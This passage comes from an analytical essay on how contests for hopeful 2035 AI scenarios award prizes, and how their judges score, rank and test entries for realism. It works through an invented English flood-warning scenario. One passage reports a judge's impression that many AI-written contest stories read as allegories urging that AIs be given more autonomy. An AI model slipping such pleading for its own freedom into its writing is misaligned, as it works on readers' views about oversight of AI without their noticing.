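| Future Vision XPRIZE | $2.6 million, 4 × $100,000, 10 × $10,000, $100,000 by public vote | Organisers choose 50, then a jury | Compelling, hopeful, technology-enabled | Over 2,500 |
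| Protopian Prize | 2 × $5,000 | Named panel of writers and others | Achievable, incremental improvement | — |
| GPU World | $40,000, $20,000, $12,000, 7 × $4,000 | Three named judges, after pre-screening | — | Open until 31 October |

Only Open Philanthropy published weights for its judging criteria. The other organisers left judges to decide how much a believable path to a future should count relative to how attractive that future was. The Protopian Prize's *Write the story of humanity's future*, for example, asks for both "plausible progress" and "liberatory futures".

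The contests also differ in the share of prize money that goes to first place. Open Philanthropy's two winners each got 22% of the total, while first place is worth 40% at GPU World and 50% at Existential Hope. At XPRIZE, first place was worth about 81% of the prizes that can be traced. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in March that $500,000 of XPRIZE's $3.5 million was for prizes still to be announced. The ten finalists' awards and the public vote account for $200,000 of that $500,000.

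### One large prize or several small ones

Entrants put in effort whether or not they win, so economists often model a contest as an auction in which every bidder pays her bid. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) uses this approach for entrants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. In this model, if each additional unit of effort is as burdensome as the last, an organiser maximises total effort by putting all the prize money into first prize.

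Suppose a contest has three entrants, each equally likely to have any ability between 0 and 1, and a unit of effort costs an entrant $1 divided by her ability. A single prize of $10,000 draws an average total of 5,000 units of effort, while two prizes of $5,000 draw only 2,500. With a second prize, a strong entrant has less to lose by missing first place, so she works less. Weaker entrants work more because they have a better chance of winning a prize, but not enough to make up the difference. Three equal prizes would draw no effort, since everyone would win one.

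Several prizes can work better than one when each extra hour is much harder for entrants to spare than the last. A student with a free weekend might happily spend ten hours on an entry, but to spend a hundred she would have to give up a job or fail an exam. Getting even more work from the strongest entrants is then expensive, and the same money may draw more work from everyone else.

This probably describes most people who entered the Existential Hope challenge. Its five $1,000 awards reward different things, such as the best institution or the best visuals, rather than serving as second prizes, so someone who can't write a whole convincing world can still focus on the part she does well. That seems a sensible way to spend $5,000 on a contest meant to get beginners thinking. It is a worse way to get one excellent scenario, because an entrant can win an award for a brilliant institution without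 explaining how it could come about.

XPRIZE had a simpler reason to concentrate its money. It wanted a feature film, and splitting $2.5 million among 25 directors who don't know one another wouldn't produce one. As a result, nearly all entrants worked for nothing. If everyone had an equal chance, each entry had a one-in-2,500 chance of winning $2.6 million, which is worth about $1,000 on average. But film-makers can't use a chance of winning to pay their actors.

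Prizes encourage effort only if entrants know about them. The Future of Life Institute planned five equal prizes of $10,000 for its 2024 contest on superintelligence, then added a $20,000 grand prize because Suzy Shepherd's film *Writing Doom* impressed the judges so much. The added prize can't have made Shepherd work harder on that film, but it might encourage people who enter the institute's next contest and hope for something similar.

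### More entrants

Each entrant has less chance of winning in a larger field, and so less incentive to work. In the model above, a single $10,000 prize draws about 1,670 units of effort from the average entrant in a field of three, 820 in a field of ten and 98 in a field of a hundred. Total effort still rises, to about 9,800 units, but judges can't combine a hundred low-effort scenarios into a good one.

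Competitors may put in less effort when there are more of them, but more entries also raise the chance that one will be outstanding. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) compared these effects in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using data from 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors reduced effort, and for problems with a fairly clear route to a solution, this mattered more and results got worse. For more uncertain problems, which drew on several areas of knowledge, the greater chance of an exceptional solution mattered more, and the best result improved.

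If the quality of entries follows a bell curve, the best of 80 will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, and the best of 2,500 about 3.5. Attracting 2,500 entrants instead of 80 therefore produces a better winner on average, unless the larger field discourages entrants so much that average quality falls by more than about 1.1 standard deviations.

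Writing a hopeful 2035 scenario is an uncertain problem in this sense, because nobody knows beforehand whether the best idea will come from an economist or a nurse. That favours open entry. Checking whether a nurse's plan for rural clinics is affordable is much more routine, and a crowd adds little to that work. An organiser could hold an open first round with short entries and then pay ten finalists to work out the budgets and dates. None of the six contests did quite this, although the Future of Life Institute let the winner of its 2022 contest correct his entry after the judges had chosen the finalists.

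### How far judges agree

Picking a winner assumes that judges can recognise the best entry. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton gave 300 essays by first-year college students to 53 readers, including teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives. The readers sorted the essays into nine grades without being told what to look for, and 101 of the essays received all nine. The average correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31, on a scale where 1 means they rank the essays identically and 0 means their grades are unrelated.

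Specialists don't agree much more closely. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies of how referees rate papers submitted to journals and found average agreement of 0.34 on a similar scale. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 applications for American medical research grants. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing strong applications with one another, much as judges do when they see only finalists.

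Averaging the scores of several judges helps, because one judge's bad mood or private enthusiasm tends to cancel out another's. If the average correlation between two judges is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels with k judges each:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When r is 0.31, the correlation is 0.57 for panels of three, 0.80 for panels of nine and 0.90 for panels of twenty. GPU World has three judges, and the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest had nine. If GPU World's judges agree about as well as Diederich's readers did, a second panel of three similar people could easily give the $40,000 to someone else. Their agreement may be higher or lower than that, since they will be choosing among ten entries that have already passed the pre-screening.

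Pre-screeners make many more decisions than the famous judges, and they make errors. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS accepted more than a fifth of its papers that year, while XPRIZE's first cut kept only about 2% of 2,500 films, so the best film may not have reached the jury.

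Adding judges can't remove a preference that they all share. If the Existential Hope team does favour worlds that follow its own course, twenty members would favour them as much as three would, though their scores would be more consistent. Averaging scores also helps entries that nobody dislikes. A strange scenario that gets 10 from two judges and 3 from a third averages 7.7 and loses to one that gets three 8s.

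### Turning pairwise votes into a ranking

In the public vote for the Future Vision XPRIZE, people saw two films at a time and were asked "Which future do you prefer?" This avoids one cause of disagreement among judges, which is that some generally give higher scores than others. But 50 films make 1,225 pairs, and most voters will see only a few of them. Some films will also, by chance, face stronger opponents than others.

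A standard solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every film a strength. If film A has strength a and film B has strength b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

a / (a + b).

In an invented example with three films, *Harbour* beats *Orchard* by 20 votes to 10, and *Orchard* beats *Comet* by 80 to 10. Nobody compares *Harbour* with *Comet*. By share of votes won, *Orchard* comes first with 90 out of 120, or 75%, and *Harbour* comes second with 20 out of 30, or 67%. *Orchard* leads because 90 of those 120 votes compared it with *Comet*, a weak film.

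The model corrects for this. If *Comet* has strength 1, *Orchard* needs strength 8 to win 80 of 90 votes, and *Harbour* needs twice that, 16, to beat *Orchard* by 20 to 10. *Harbour* therefore comes first. The model also predicts that *Harbour* would win 16 of 17 votes against *Comet*, although no voter has compared the two. With 50 films, the results usually contain small contradictions, so a computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

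The model assumes that one number can sum up a film's appeal, so no set of strengths could describe voters who preferred *Harbour* to *Orchard*, *Orchard* to *Comet* and *Comet* to *Harbour*. It also ranks films only against one another, so the ranking doesn't show whether the winner was good or just the best of a bad field.

A bigger limitation is that people vote for the future they prefer, and they can prefer one without finding it believable. Existential Hope also uses a vote for its $10,000 meme prize. Its staff choose the finalists, and the Foresight Institute's community picks the winner. The four criteria include whether an entry shows a "hopeful and possible vision" and whether people would share it widely. Voters who have only a minute will probably find the second easier to judge.

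### What the weights do

Diederich and his colleagues found that their readers fell into groups that cared most about different qualities, such as ideas, grammar or organisation. Much of the disagreement came from readers weighting the same qualities differently. An organiser who publishes criteria without weights makes the same disagreement more likely among judges.

Suppose two people enter the Existential Hope challenge. One writes a vivid world in which AI doctors live in every village well, but says little about how that world came about. The other follows one health district through two budgets and a failed trial. A judge scores both out of 10 on the four criteria in *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*.

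| Criterion | Vivid entry | Careful entry | Weight in rubric A | Weight in rubric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | 9 | 5 | 25% | 15% |
| Ambition grounded in reality | 4 | 8 | 25% | 35% |
| Coherence | 6 | 8 | 25% | 35% |
| Hopefulness | 9 | 6 | 25% | 15% |

The vivid entry wins by 7.00 to 6.75 under rubric A, and the careful entry wins by 7.25 to 6.20 under rubric B, although the judge's opinion of each entry is the same under both rubrics. With each pair of criteria weighted equally, as here, the careful entry wins once groundedness and coherence together count for more than about 54% of the score.

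Scoring weights also change what people write, if entrants learn them in time. An entrant with one free evening can probably raise either her imagination score or her groundedness score by a point. Under rubric B, a point for imagination adds 0.15 to her total and a point for groundedness adds 0.35, so she should spend the evening on the health district's budget.

A criterion's influence on the results depends on how much its scores vary, as well as on its weight. Every entrant to a contest for hopeful futures tries to be hopeful, so judges may give nearly all of them a 7 or an 8 for hopefulness. If imagination scores run from 2 to 10, imagination will decide most of the results even under equal weights. An organiser who cares about the path can instead set a minimum score for groundedness. A minimum of 5 would eliminate the vivid entry under both rubrics, although with only a few judges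 it might sometimes eliminate a good entry by accident.

### Entries written with AI

Judges of a contest that allows AI need to know how well AI writes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and leading AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers, who had training in creative writing, strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the expert readers preferred the AI's passages for both quality and style.

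Those passages were no longer than 450 words, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can keep a plot or a 20-year timeline consistent. AI has also improved a lot since then, so a contest in 2026 shouldn't rely on AI prose being bad.

It is hard to judge an idea from its written description alone. In earlier work, experts rated research ideas from AI as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either AI or a person, and reviewers scored the results. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which erased the AI ideas' lead. Nobody can test a 2035 scenario by carrying it out, so judges have to rely on the groundedness score to catch ideas that look better on paper than they would prove in practice.

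Sameness is a problem even when each entry is good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. A reader may find one of these answers rather good, but would probably think less of it after reading dozens like it. This supports GPU World's warning about AI-written entries.

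Similarity among entries also removes much of the benefit of a large field. The best of 2,500 independent entries would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the entries varied only half as much, the best would be about 1.75 of those standard deviations above the mean. The best of 80 independent entries would be higher, at 2.4.

A shared theme can be harder to notice than a shared metaphor. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the forum user networked quotes Gwern Branwen, one of GPU World's judges, on a contest for fiction written by AI. Branwen thought that a large fraction of the stories could be read as allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. Most of the judges had not noticed. Allegories are easy to find if one looks for them, and a fair test would compare these stories with human-written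 ones on the same subjects. But if Branwen is right, this matters especially for a contest about the future of AI, because a view about how much freedom AI should have could spread through the entries without any entrant choosing it.

Judges can sometimes tell whether a person or AI wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 nonfiction articles, some by people and some by AI, to five readers who often used AI for writing. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI text had been altered to avoid detection. People who rarely used AI for writing did little better than guessing. An organiser who wants to detect AI should therefore choose readers with that experience, and even a distinguished novelist may be a poor choice if they avoid chatbots. Software is less dependable against a determined entrant. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment,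 the best detectors flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary models but only 3% of those from the specially trained ones.

For most contests, "Did AI write this?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer. An entrant may come up with a scenario about a health district herself, ask a chatbot what could go wrong with the budget, and rewrite its reply. Diamandis told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he didn't want an AI to write a script and make the film "without a human in the loop". That entrant would easily meet this condition. Judges could test whether finalists understand the worlds they described, whichever tools they used, by asking them to explain their choices in a short interview.

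Organisers can also limit the number of entries per person. Existential Hope allows AI in its meme prize and sets no limit on submissions, so someone with a chatbot can enter a hundred memes in an afternoon to improve their chances of winning. Open Philanthropy accepted any number of essays but limited each person to one prize. GPU World accepts one entry per person, so an entrant who generates a hundred stories has to read them and choose one.

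## What makes a 2035 scenario realistic

Judges need criteria beyond intuition to mark an entry for groundedness. They can check how likely the chain of events is, whether the parts of the imagined world are consistent with each other, whether people could bring that world about by 2035, and what the writer assumes about AI.

The scenario below, invented to try out these checks, is set in England. It follows the pattern of Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet*, with one technology, one institution and one crisis that people overcome.

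| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2028 | In tests, an AI system predicts 36 hours ahead which streets will flood |
| 2029 | The Environment Agency, which issues England's flood warnings, adopts it in two river valleys |
| 2030 | Insurers and the Treasury fund a pilot that pays £300 to each household on a warned street before the water arrives |
| 2031 | The pilot saves insurers more than it costs |
| 2031 | A river gauge fails, the system misses a flood, and two people drown |
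| 2032 | Ministers keep the pilot going |
| 2032 | Duty forecasters gain the power to override the AI, and volunteer wardens start checking the gauges |
| 2033 | Parliament creates a national Early Flood Fund, paid for by a levy on home insurance |
| 2035 | Every flood-prone street has a water sensor and belongs to the scheme |
| 2035 | In a wet November, 40,000 households receive their £300 before the flood |

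A household might spend the money on hiring a van or paying a neighbour's son to carry the sofa upstairs. Because the worksheet's premise is that AI has disrupted office work, many of the wardens are insurance clerks who have lost their jobs.

### The odds of the whole chain

By the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

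The same multiplication applies to longer chains of events. If the ten events in the table are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance, the same as the ten-step example in the first section. For the scenario to have an even chance, each event would need a chance of about 93%.

Events in a story are rarely independent. When each of ten events has an 80% chance by itself, the chance that all ten happen can be as high as 80% if a single cause decides them all, or as low as zero if they make one another less likely. A judge should therefore look for shared causes. If ministers stand by the pilot after two deaths, they probably like it enough to legislate, so the judge should then give the 2033 law more than an 80% chance.

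People often break the conjunction rule when the added detail is a cause. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters made the same mistake about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, estimating a 0.22% chance of the fall alone and a 0.36% chance of the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

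Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions, so no forecaster contradicted herself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded the second group of a danger the first group hadn't considered. That makes the mistake more forgivable, but the two averages still can't both be right, because every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension.

In another of their experiments, students saw both versions. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than just that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers gave the age to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error, so the connection between age and heart attacks accounted for much of it. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and then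 don't lower that estimate enough to account for the chance of the cause. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a suspension 30% of the time, the chance of both is 0.3%, but a forecaster who starts from 30% may settle on a much higher figure.

The clerks in the flood scenario are a detail of this kind. They explain where the wardens come from, but retired farmers could check the gauges just as well.

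Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios are biased towards plans succeeding. A plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. A lawsuit, a hacked payment system or three dry winters might each have only a 7% chance of stopping the flood scheme. With ten such obstacles, if they are independent, the chance that at least one stops it is about 52%.

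### A story that stands for many others

Writers can fairly reply to the 11% that a scenario stands for many similar futures, which together are much more likely than any one of them. A writer who dates the flood law to 2033 doesn't mean that a law in 2034 would prove her wrong.

How much more likely depends on how many ways there are around each obstacle. Suppose half the time when an event in the table fails to happen, something else does the same job, such as a charity funding the pilot after insurers refuse. Each link then holds 90% of the time, and the whole chain has a 35% chance of holding. If something else does the job three-quarters of the time, each link holds 95% of the time and the chain has a 60% chance.

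This reply works only if the writer says what the family of futures has in common. For the flood scenario, it might be that by the end of 2035 a public scheme in England pays households before a flood, based on an AI forecast. That family would include a version in which nobody drowns, but not one in which a single insurer texts its own customers. If the writer says only that "AI helps with floods", the family includes nearly every possible future, and a reader learns nothing by agreeing.

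### Adding up the influences

A scenario can also fail because its parts undermine one another, even if each seems reasonable. This is hard to notice through thought alone when there are more than a few parts. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, points out that ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways and, if each has three possible states, form about 59,000 combinations. Psychological research suggests that people can keep track of about seven interacting things at once, and perhaps fewer.

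Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. The method needs only addition:

1. Choose the factors that matter and list the possible states of each.
2. For each pair of factors, judge how strongly each state of one directly promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 to +3.
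3. Take a scenario, which means one state for each factor. For every state of every factor, add up the influences from the states chosen for the other factors.
4. Call the scenario consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the chosen one.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes the last step as an inequality, which must hold for every factor j and each of its states l:

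Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l).

Here zᵢ is the state chosen for factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the influence of state k of factor i on state l of factor j.

Three factors from the flood scenario show how this works: whether people trust the warnings, whether the fund exists, and whether warnings go out 36 or 12 hours ahead. The table below shows how the factor in each row influences the factor in each column. The numbers are judgments invented for this example.

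| | High trust | Low trust | Fund | No fund | 36 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | | | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Low trust | | | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund | +1 | −1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| No fund | 0 | 0 | | | +1 | −1 |
| 36 hours | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | | |
| 12 hours | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |

Forecasts made 36 hours ahead produce more false alarms, which reduce trust and make the fund more expensive. People forgive a false alarm a little more readily if they received £300 for it, and voters who trust the warnings are more willing to pay the levy. Because each false alarm costs the fund £300 a household, forecasters also come under pressure to wait until they are surer.

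The scenario as first written has high trust, a fund and 36-hour warnings. Two of these three factors fail because their alternatives score higher. High trust scores −1 (+1 from the fund and −2 from the 36-hour warnings), while low trust scores +1. The 36-hour warnings score −2, while 12-hour warnings score +2. The fund passes because it scores +1 (+2 − 1), while having no fund scores −1.

The obvious repair, switching both at once to low trust and 12-hour warnings, creates two new problems. Distrustful voters turn against the fund, and the more accurate warnings win back their trust. Switching trust and the fund to match gives high trust, no fund and 12-hour warnings. A third round of switches restores the original scenario, so the writer could repeat the cycle forever.

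She gets a better result by changing only the factor that fits worst. The gap is 4 points for the timing of warnings and 2 for trust, so she switches to 12-hour warnings. High trust now scores +2, the fund +3 and the 12-hour warnings +2, and the scenario is consistent. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one has low trust, no fund and 36-hour warnings. In that scenario, warnings cost the agency nothing, so it issues too many and people ignore them.

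In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent.

A sceptic can dispute the numbers in the flood matrix, and the method makes it easy to see which ones matter. For instance, if a separate body paid the households, forecasters might not care what false alarms cost. Both of the fund's influences on timing would then be 0, and 36-hour warnings would pass on a tie. Trust would still fail unless the payments raised it by 2 instead of 1. The writer and the sceptic can now argue about whether £300 makes up for a false alarm, which is much better than arguing about whether the scenario "feels right".

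Consistency has limits as a standard. One that Weimer-Jehle lists is that the method studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) objects to using versions of the method without probabilities in risk assessment, where people usually want an estimate no lower than the true risk. An inconsistent combination of conditions might last only a week, but a flood during that week could still drown people. This objection has less force in a contest, where the writer is describing a world she wants to last.

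### Sorting 512 futures into five

Morphological analysis is a simpler way of checking combinations. The analyst lists the factors and their possible states, writes out every combination, and removes those whose states can't or shouldn't go together. The Centre for Future Generations used this method to build five AI scenarios with ten endings, which it published in 2025.

Its staff began with 25 factors and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. The nine include whether AI agents are economically useful, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. Each factor is a yes-or-no question, so there are 512 combinations.

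The staff then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude. For example, they removed every combination with an escalating AI race between the US and China but no automated AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't care enough without it. Taken literally, the four exclusions that the Centre explains would leave 210 combinations. The staff grouped what remained into about ten typical futures, and 20 outside experts commented on drafts. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but in response to feedback they added a second ending in which the rivalry simply continues.

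| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses | A Bright Winter, Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable agents and gain control of the market | The Agent Economy, Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia, Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete with state-backed projects | Hot War, Multipolar World |
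| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | The Cognitive Revolution, Loss of Control |

The grouping applies the reply that a scenario stands for a family of scenarios. If changing one answer didn't alter what a policymaker should do, the staff treated the result as the same scenario.

Some of the exclusions reflect the Centre's purpose more than how likely the scenarios are. It left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A contest entrant who chose her background from the Centre's list would therefore miss one of the more hopeful possibilities. The exclusions also depend on exact definitions. In its list of factors, the Centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year. But where it explains why such a lead can't coexist with a clear front-runner, it defines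 the lead as at least a year. The exclusion makes sense only under the first definition, because an American company a year ahead of everybody would be a clear front-runner and would also meet the second.

The original flood scenario would probably have passed a morphological analysis, because high trust, a fund and 36-hour warnings could all exist together on the day the fund opened. But each changes the others afterwards, and a list of forbidden pairs doesn't capture that.

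### Getting there from today

A scenario can be coherent even if no believable series of events leads to it from the present. In an experiment reported in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, trained participants wrote scenarios about the six months after a ban on Syrian refugees entering Turkey. The scenarios were more likely to be high in quality on coherence than on any other criterion, including plausibility.

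To check a route, a judge needs to know who acts at each step and what they gain from it. In the flood scenario, the insurers have to pay for the pilot. Suppose one in ten 36-hour warnings is followed by a flood, and a household that acts on it saves belongings worth £2,000. The insurer pays £300 per warning to save £200 on average, so it has no reason to take part. If one in three 12-hour warnings is followed by a flood and the household saves £1,500, the average saving is £500 and the insurer gains £200. Later warnings therefore suit the insurers and also do better on the consistency check. The drawback is that 12 hours is enough time to move a car and roll up a carpet, but not to fit a flood door.

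A motive can also make a weak step look strong. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding included a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, even though a killing with that motive can't be more likely than a killing for any reason. A judge should therefore check whether a motive is strong enough, as with the insurers, and not give credit just because a scenario includes one.

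The dates need checking against how long similar things have taken.

| Part of the flood scenario | Time allowed | Comparable case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts go from tests to regular use | About a year | DeepMind published its AI weather model GraphCast in November 2023. The European weather centre ECMWF put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025 | 15 months |
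| The fund goes from law to first payments | 2 years | Flood Re, which helps keep British flood insurance affordable, became law in May 2014 and opened in April 2016 | 23 months |
| Warnings reach people's phones | None, since the system exists | The British government tried out emergency phone alerts in 2013 and first tested them nationally in April 2023 | Nearly 10 years |
| Sensors reach every flood-prone street | 2 years | In 2009 the government planned to put smart energy meters in every British home by 2020. About two-thirds of meters were smart by the end of 2024 | 15 years, and unfinished |

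The forecasts and the fund look feasible. The phone alerts would have made the scenario unrealistic if England had still needed to build them, which is a good reason to use infrastructure that already exists. The sensors are far from feasible in the time allowed, because at the smart meters' average pace of about 4% a year, two years of work would reach less than a tenth of the streets. The writer could have installation start in 2029 or limit the scheme in 2035 to the worst tenth of streets. She was right not to rely on a large barrier, since London's came into use 29 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it.

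A writer can nearly always find a fast precedent. Drug companies developed COVID vaccines in under a year, but they had enormous public funding and a disease that was killing thousands of people a day, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly other medicines could appear. Two deaths in one valley wouldn't speed up a flood programme as much. The safest method is to choose several comparisons before setting the dates, and to explain why the scenario should go faster than the slow ones.

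A realistic scenario also accounts for elections. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029 and another by 2034, so a government that didn't create the fund may have to make its first payments. A new minister might cancel the fund because it was her predecessor's project, even though the cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Paying 40,000 households before one real flood and two false alarms would cost £36 million, or £1.80 on each of 20 million insurance policies.

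### Assumptions about AI, with dates on them

Every 2035 scenario contains a guess about how quickly AI improves, and readers can't check it unless the writer states it. She should also describe early signs that would show she was wrong.

| Assumption in the flood scenario | Sign that it is wrong | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| AI can forecast floods street by street | By the end of 2028, no trial in which a third of 12-hour warnings precede a flood | Payments go to whole districts at a much higher cost, or stop |
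| People still decide when to warn | By 2031, duty forecasters approve over 99.9% of the AI's warnings without looking at the data | The power to override protects nobody, so the response to the drownings has to be something else |
| AI changes the country slowly enough for ordinary politics to continue | Before 2030, AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold | Almost everything except the rain |

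The Centre for Future Generations sets its threshold for automated AI research at a threefold speed-up. It gave its factors measurable definitions like this one so that readers can use them as warning signs even if they dislike the scenarios.

A useful sign is much more likely to appear if the assumption is wrong than if it is right. Suppose the writer is 60% confident that people will still decide when to issue warnings. She expects a 10% chance of seeing careless approvals by 2031 if she is right, and a 70% chance if she is wrong. If the sign appears, her confidence should fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 18%. If it doesn't, her confidence should rise to about 82%. A sign such as "AI raises concerns about oversight" would appear in either case, so it shouldn't change her confidence.

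The Centre states its assumptions at the start of each scenario. In Plateau, high-quality data runs out, agents get lost in long tasks, companies adopt AI slowly, and investors stop funding larger data centres. The last assumption is the easiest to check because companies report their spending every quarter, and the investment plans of 2026 are already strong evidence against it.

A writer can also test her scenario against all five of the Centre's backgrounds. The flood fund would do well in A Bright Winter, where specialised AI keeps getting cheaper and more useful. In Decentralised Mayhem, ransomware overwhelms local governments, so the fund would need protection against criminals who fake a flood to collect the money. In Silicon Blackmail, the Environment Agency might depend on a supplier that could charge whatever it liked, so the writer would have to decide whether the agency owns its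 forecasting system. In Hot War, the fund would probably lose its budget. It is hard to say what an insurance policy would be after a take-off.

The scenario is now smaller. Warnings go out 12 hours ahead, the scheme covers the worst tenth of streets, and a few thousand households get paid in the wet November of 2035. This version is more realistic than the first but less exciting, and if a contest doesn't publish the weights for its judging criteria, the writer has little idea which version to submit.

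### What people go by

People could use these checks to judge realism, but they don't necessarily do so. According to Urueña's *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019), researchers treat plausibility as necessary for a good scenario but have no consensus on what it means or how to apply it. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek and colleagues tried to make the idea practical with a set of indications that a scenario could occur, which they illustrated with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* suggests combining the two concepts. Planners could, for example, report the flood scenario's 11% next to the reasons for each step.

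Those papers mostly concern how people ought to think about plausibility. In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) asks what makes a scenario plausible to the people who use it, drawing on the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics. She considers plausibility one of the field's less explored ideas, although everyone relies on it.

People judge scenarios partly by familiarity. *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* (Braunreiter et al., 2023) found that executives of Swiss energy utilities often used only a few of the many published energy scenarios, and that knowing the publisher and the style of reporting was important in their choice. This saves time, since few executives can check a complex energy model themselves. But people use several scenarios to see futures they hadn't considered, and they are less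 likely to find those in reports that resemble the ones they already know.

Judges may also favour futures that resemble the present. A scenario written in 2016 in which a virus closed most of the world's schools in 2020 would probably have lost marks for realism. Derbyshire (2025) points out in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that planners ask for "plausible" futures partly to get people to think beyond "probable" ones, but that this doesn't widen people's thinking if they take the two words to mean much the same thing.

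The flood scenario benefits from familiarity. A British reader knows about wet Novembers, insurance levies and ministers who order reviews, so she may accept the story before checking it. A story about a Kenyan mobile-money company running England's flood payments might strike her as odd, even though such companies have far more experience of sending small sums to millions of phones.

An organiser could test how much storytelling sways readers by repeating the Istanbul experiment with a few dozen of them. Half would estimate the chance that, by 2035, a public scheme in England will pay households before a flood. The other half would read the full scenario, including the drownings and the clerks made redundant, and estimate the chance that all of it will happen. If the second group's estimates were higher, the organiser would know not to rely on readers' impressions when scoring for realism.

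## What makes a 2035 scenario hopeful

A reader could believe every step of the revised flood scenario and still find nothing hopeful in it. People use "hopeful" in at least three ways, and small changes to the scenario show how they differ.

Sometimes people call a scenario hopeful only because its end state is good. For example, if the 2030s are so dry that England's rivers stop flooding, nobody needs a flood fund in 2035. Apart from the harm to farmers, that is a pleasant future, but nobody brought it about, so it doesn't teach a reader in 2026 what to do.

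Sometimes people call a scenario hopeful because its end state is better than today or than a future they fear. Suppose floods damage 10,000 homes a year now, heavier rain would raise this to 30,000 by 2035, and good warnings and defences hold it at 20,000. That is a third fewer than feared but twice as many as today. "Hall of Mirrors", the 2022 entry with its AGI in quarantine, looks hopeful to someone who expected AI to kill everybody, but much less so to someone who was fairly happy in 2022.

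Other people call a future hopeful because they could help bring it about. The psychologist C. R. Snyder built a theory of hope on this idea. A hopeful person has a goal, can think of routes to it (pathways) and believes she can follow them (agency). *Turning Hope Thoughts Into Goal-Directed Behavior* (Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2002) says that people with high hope also see obstacles as challenges. By Snyder's account, the dry 2030s are not hopeful, because nobody has a way to make it rain less.

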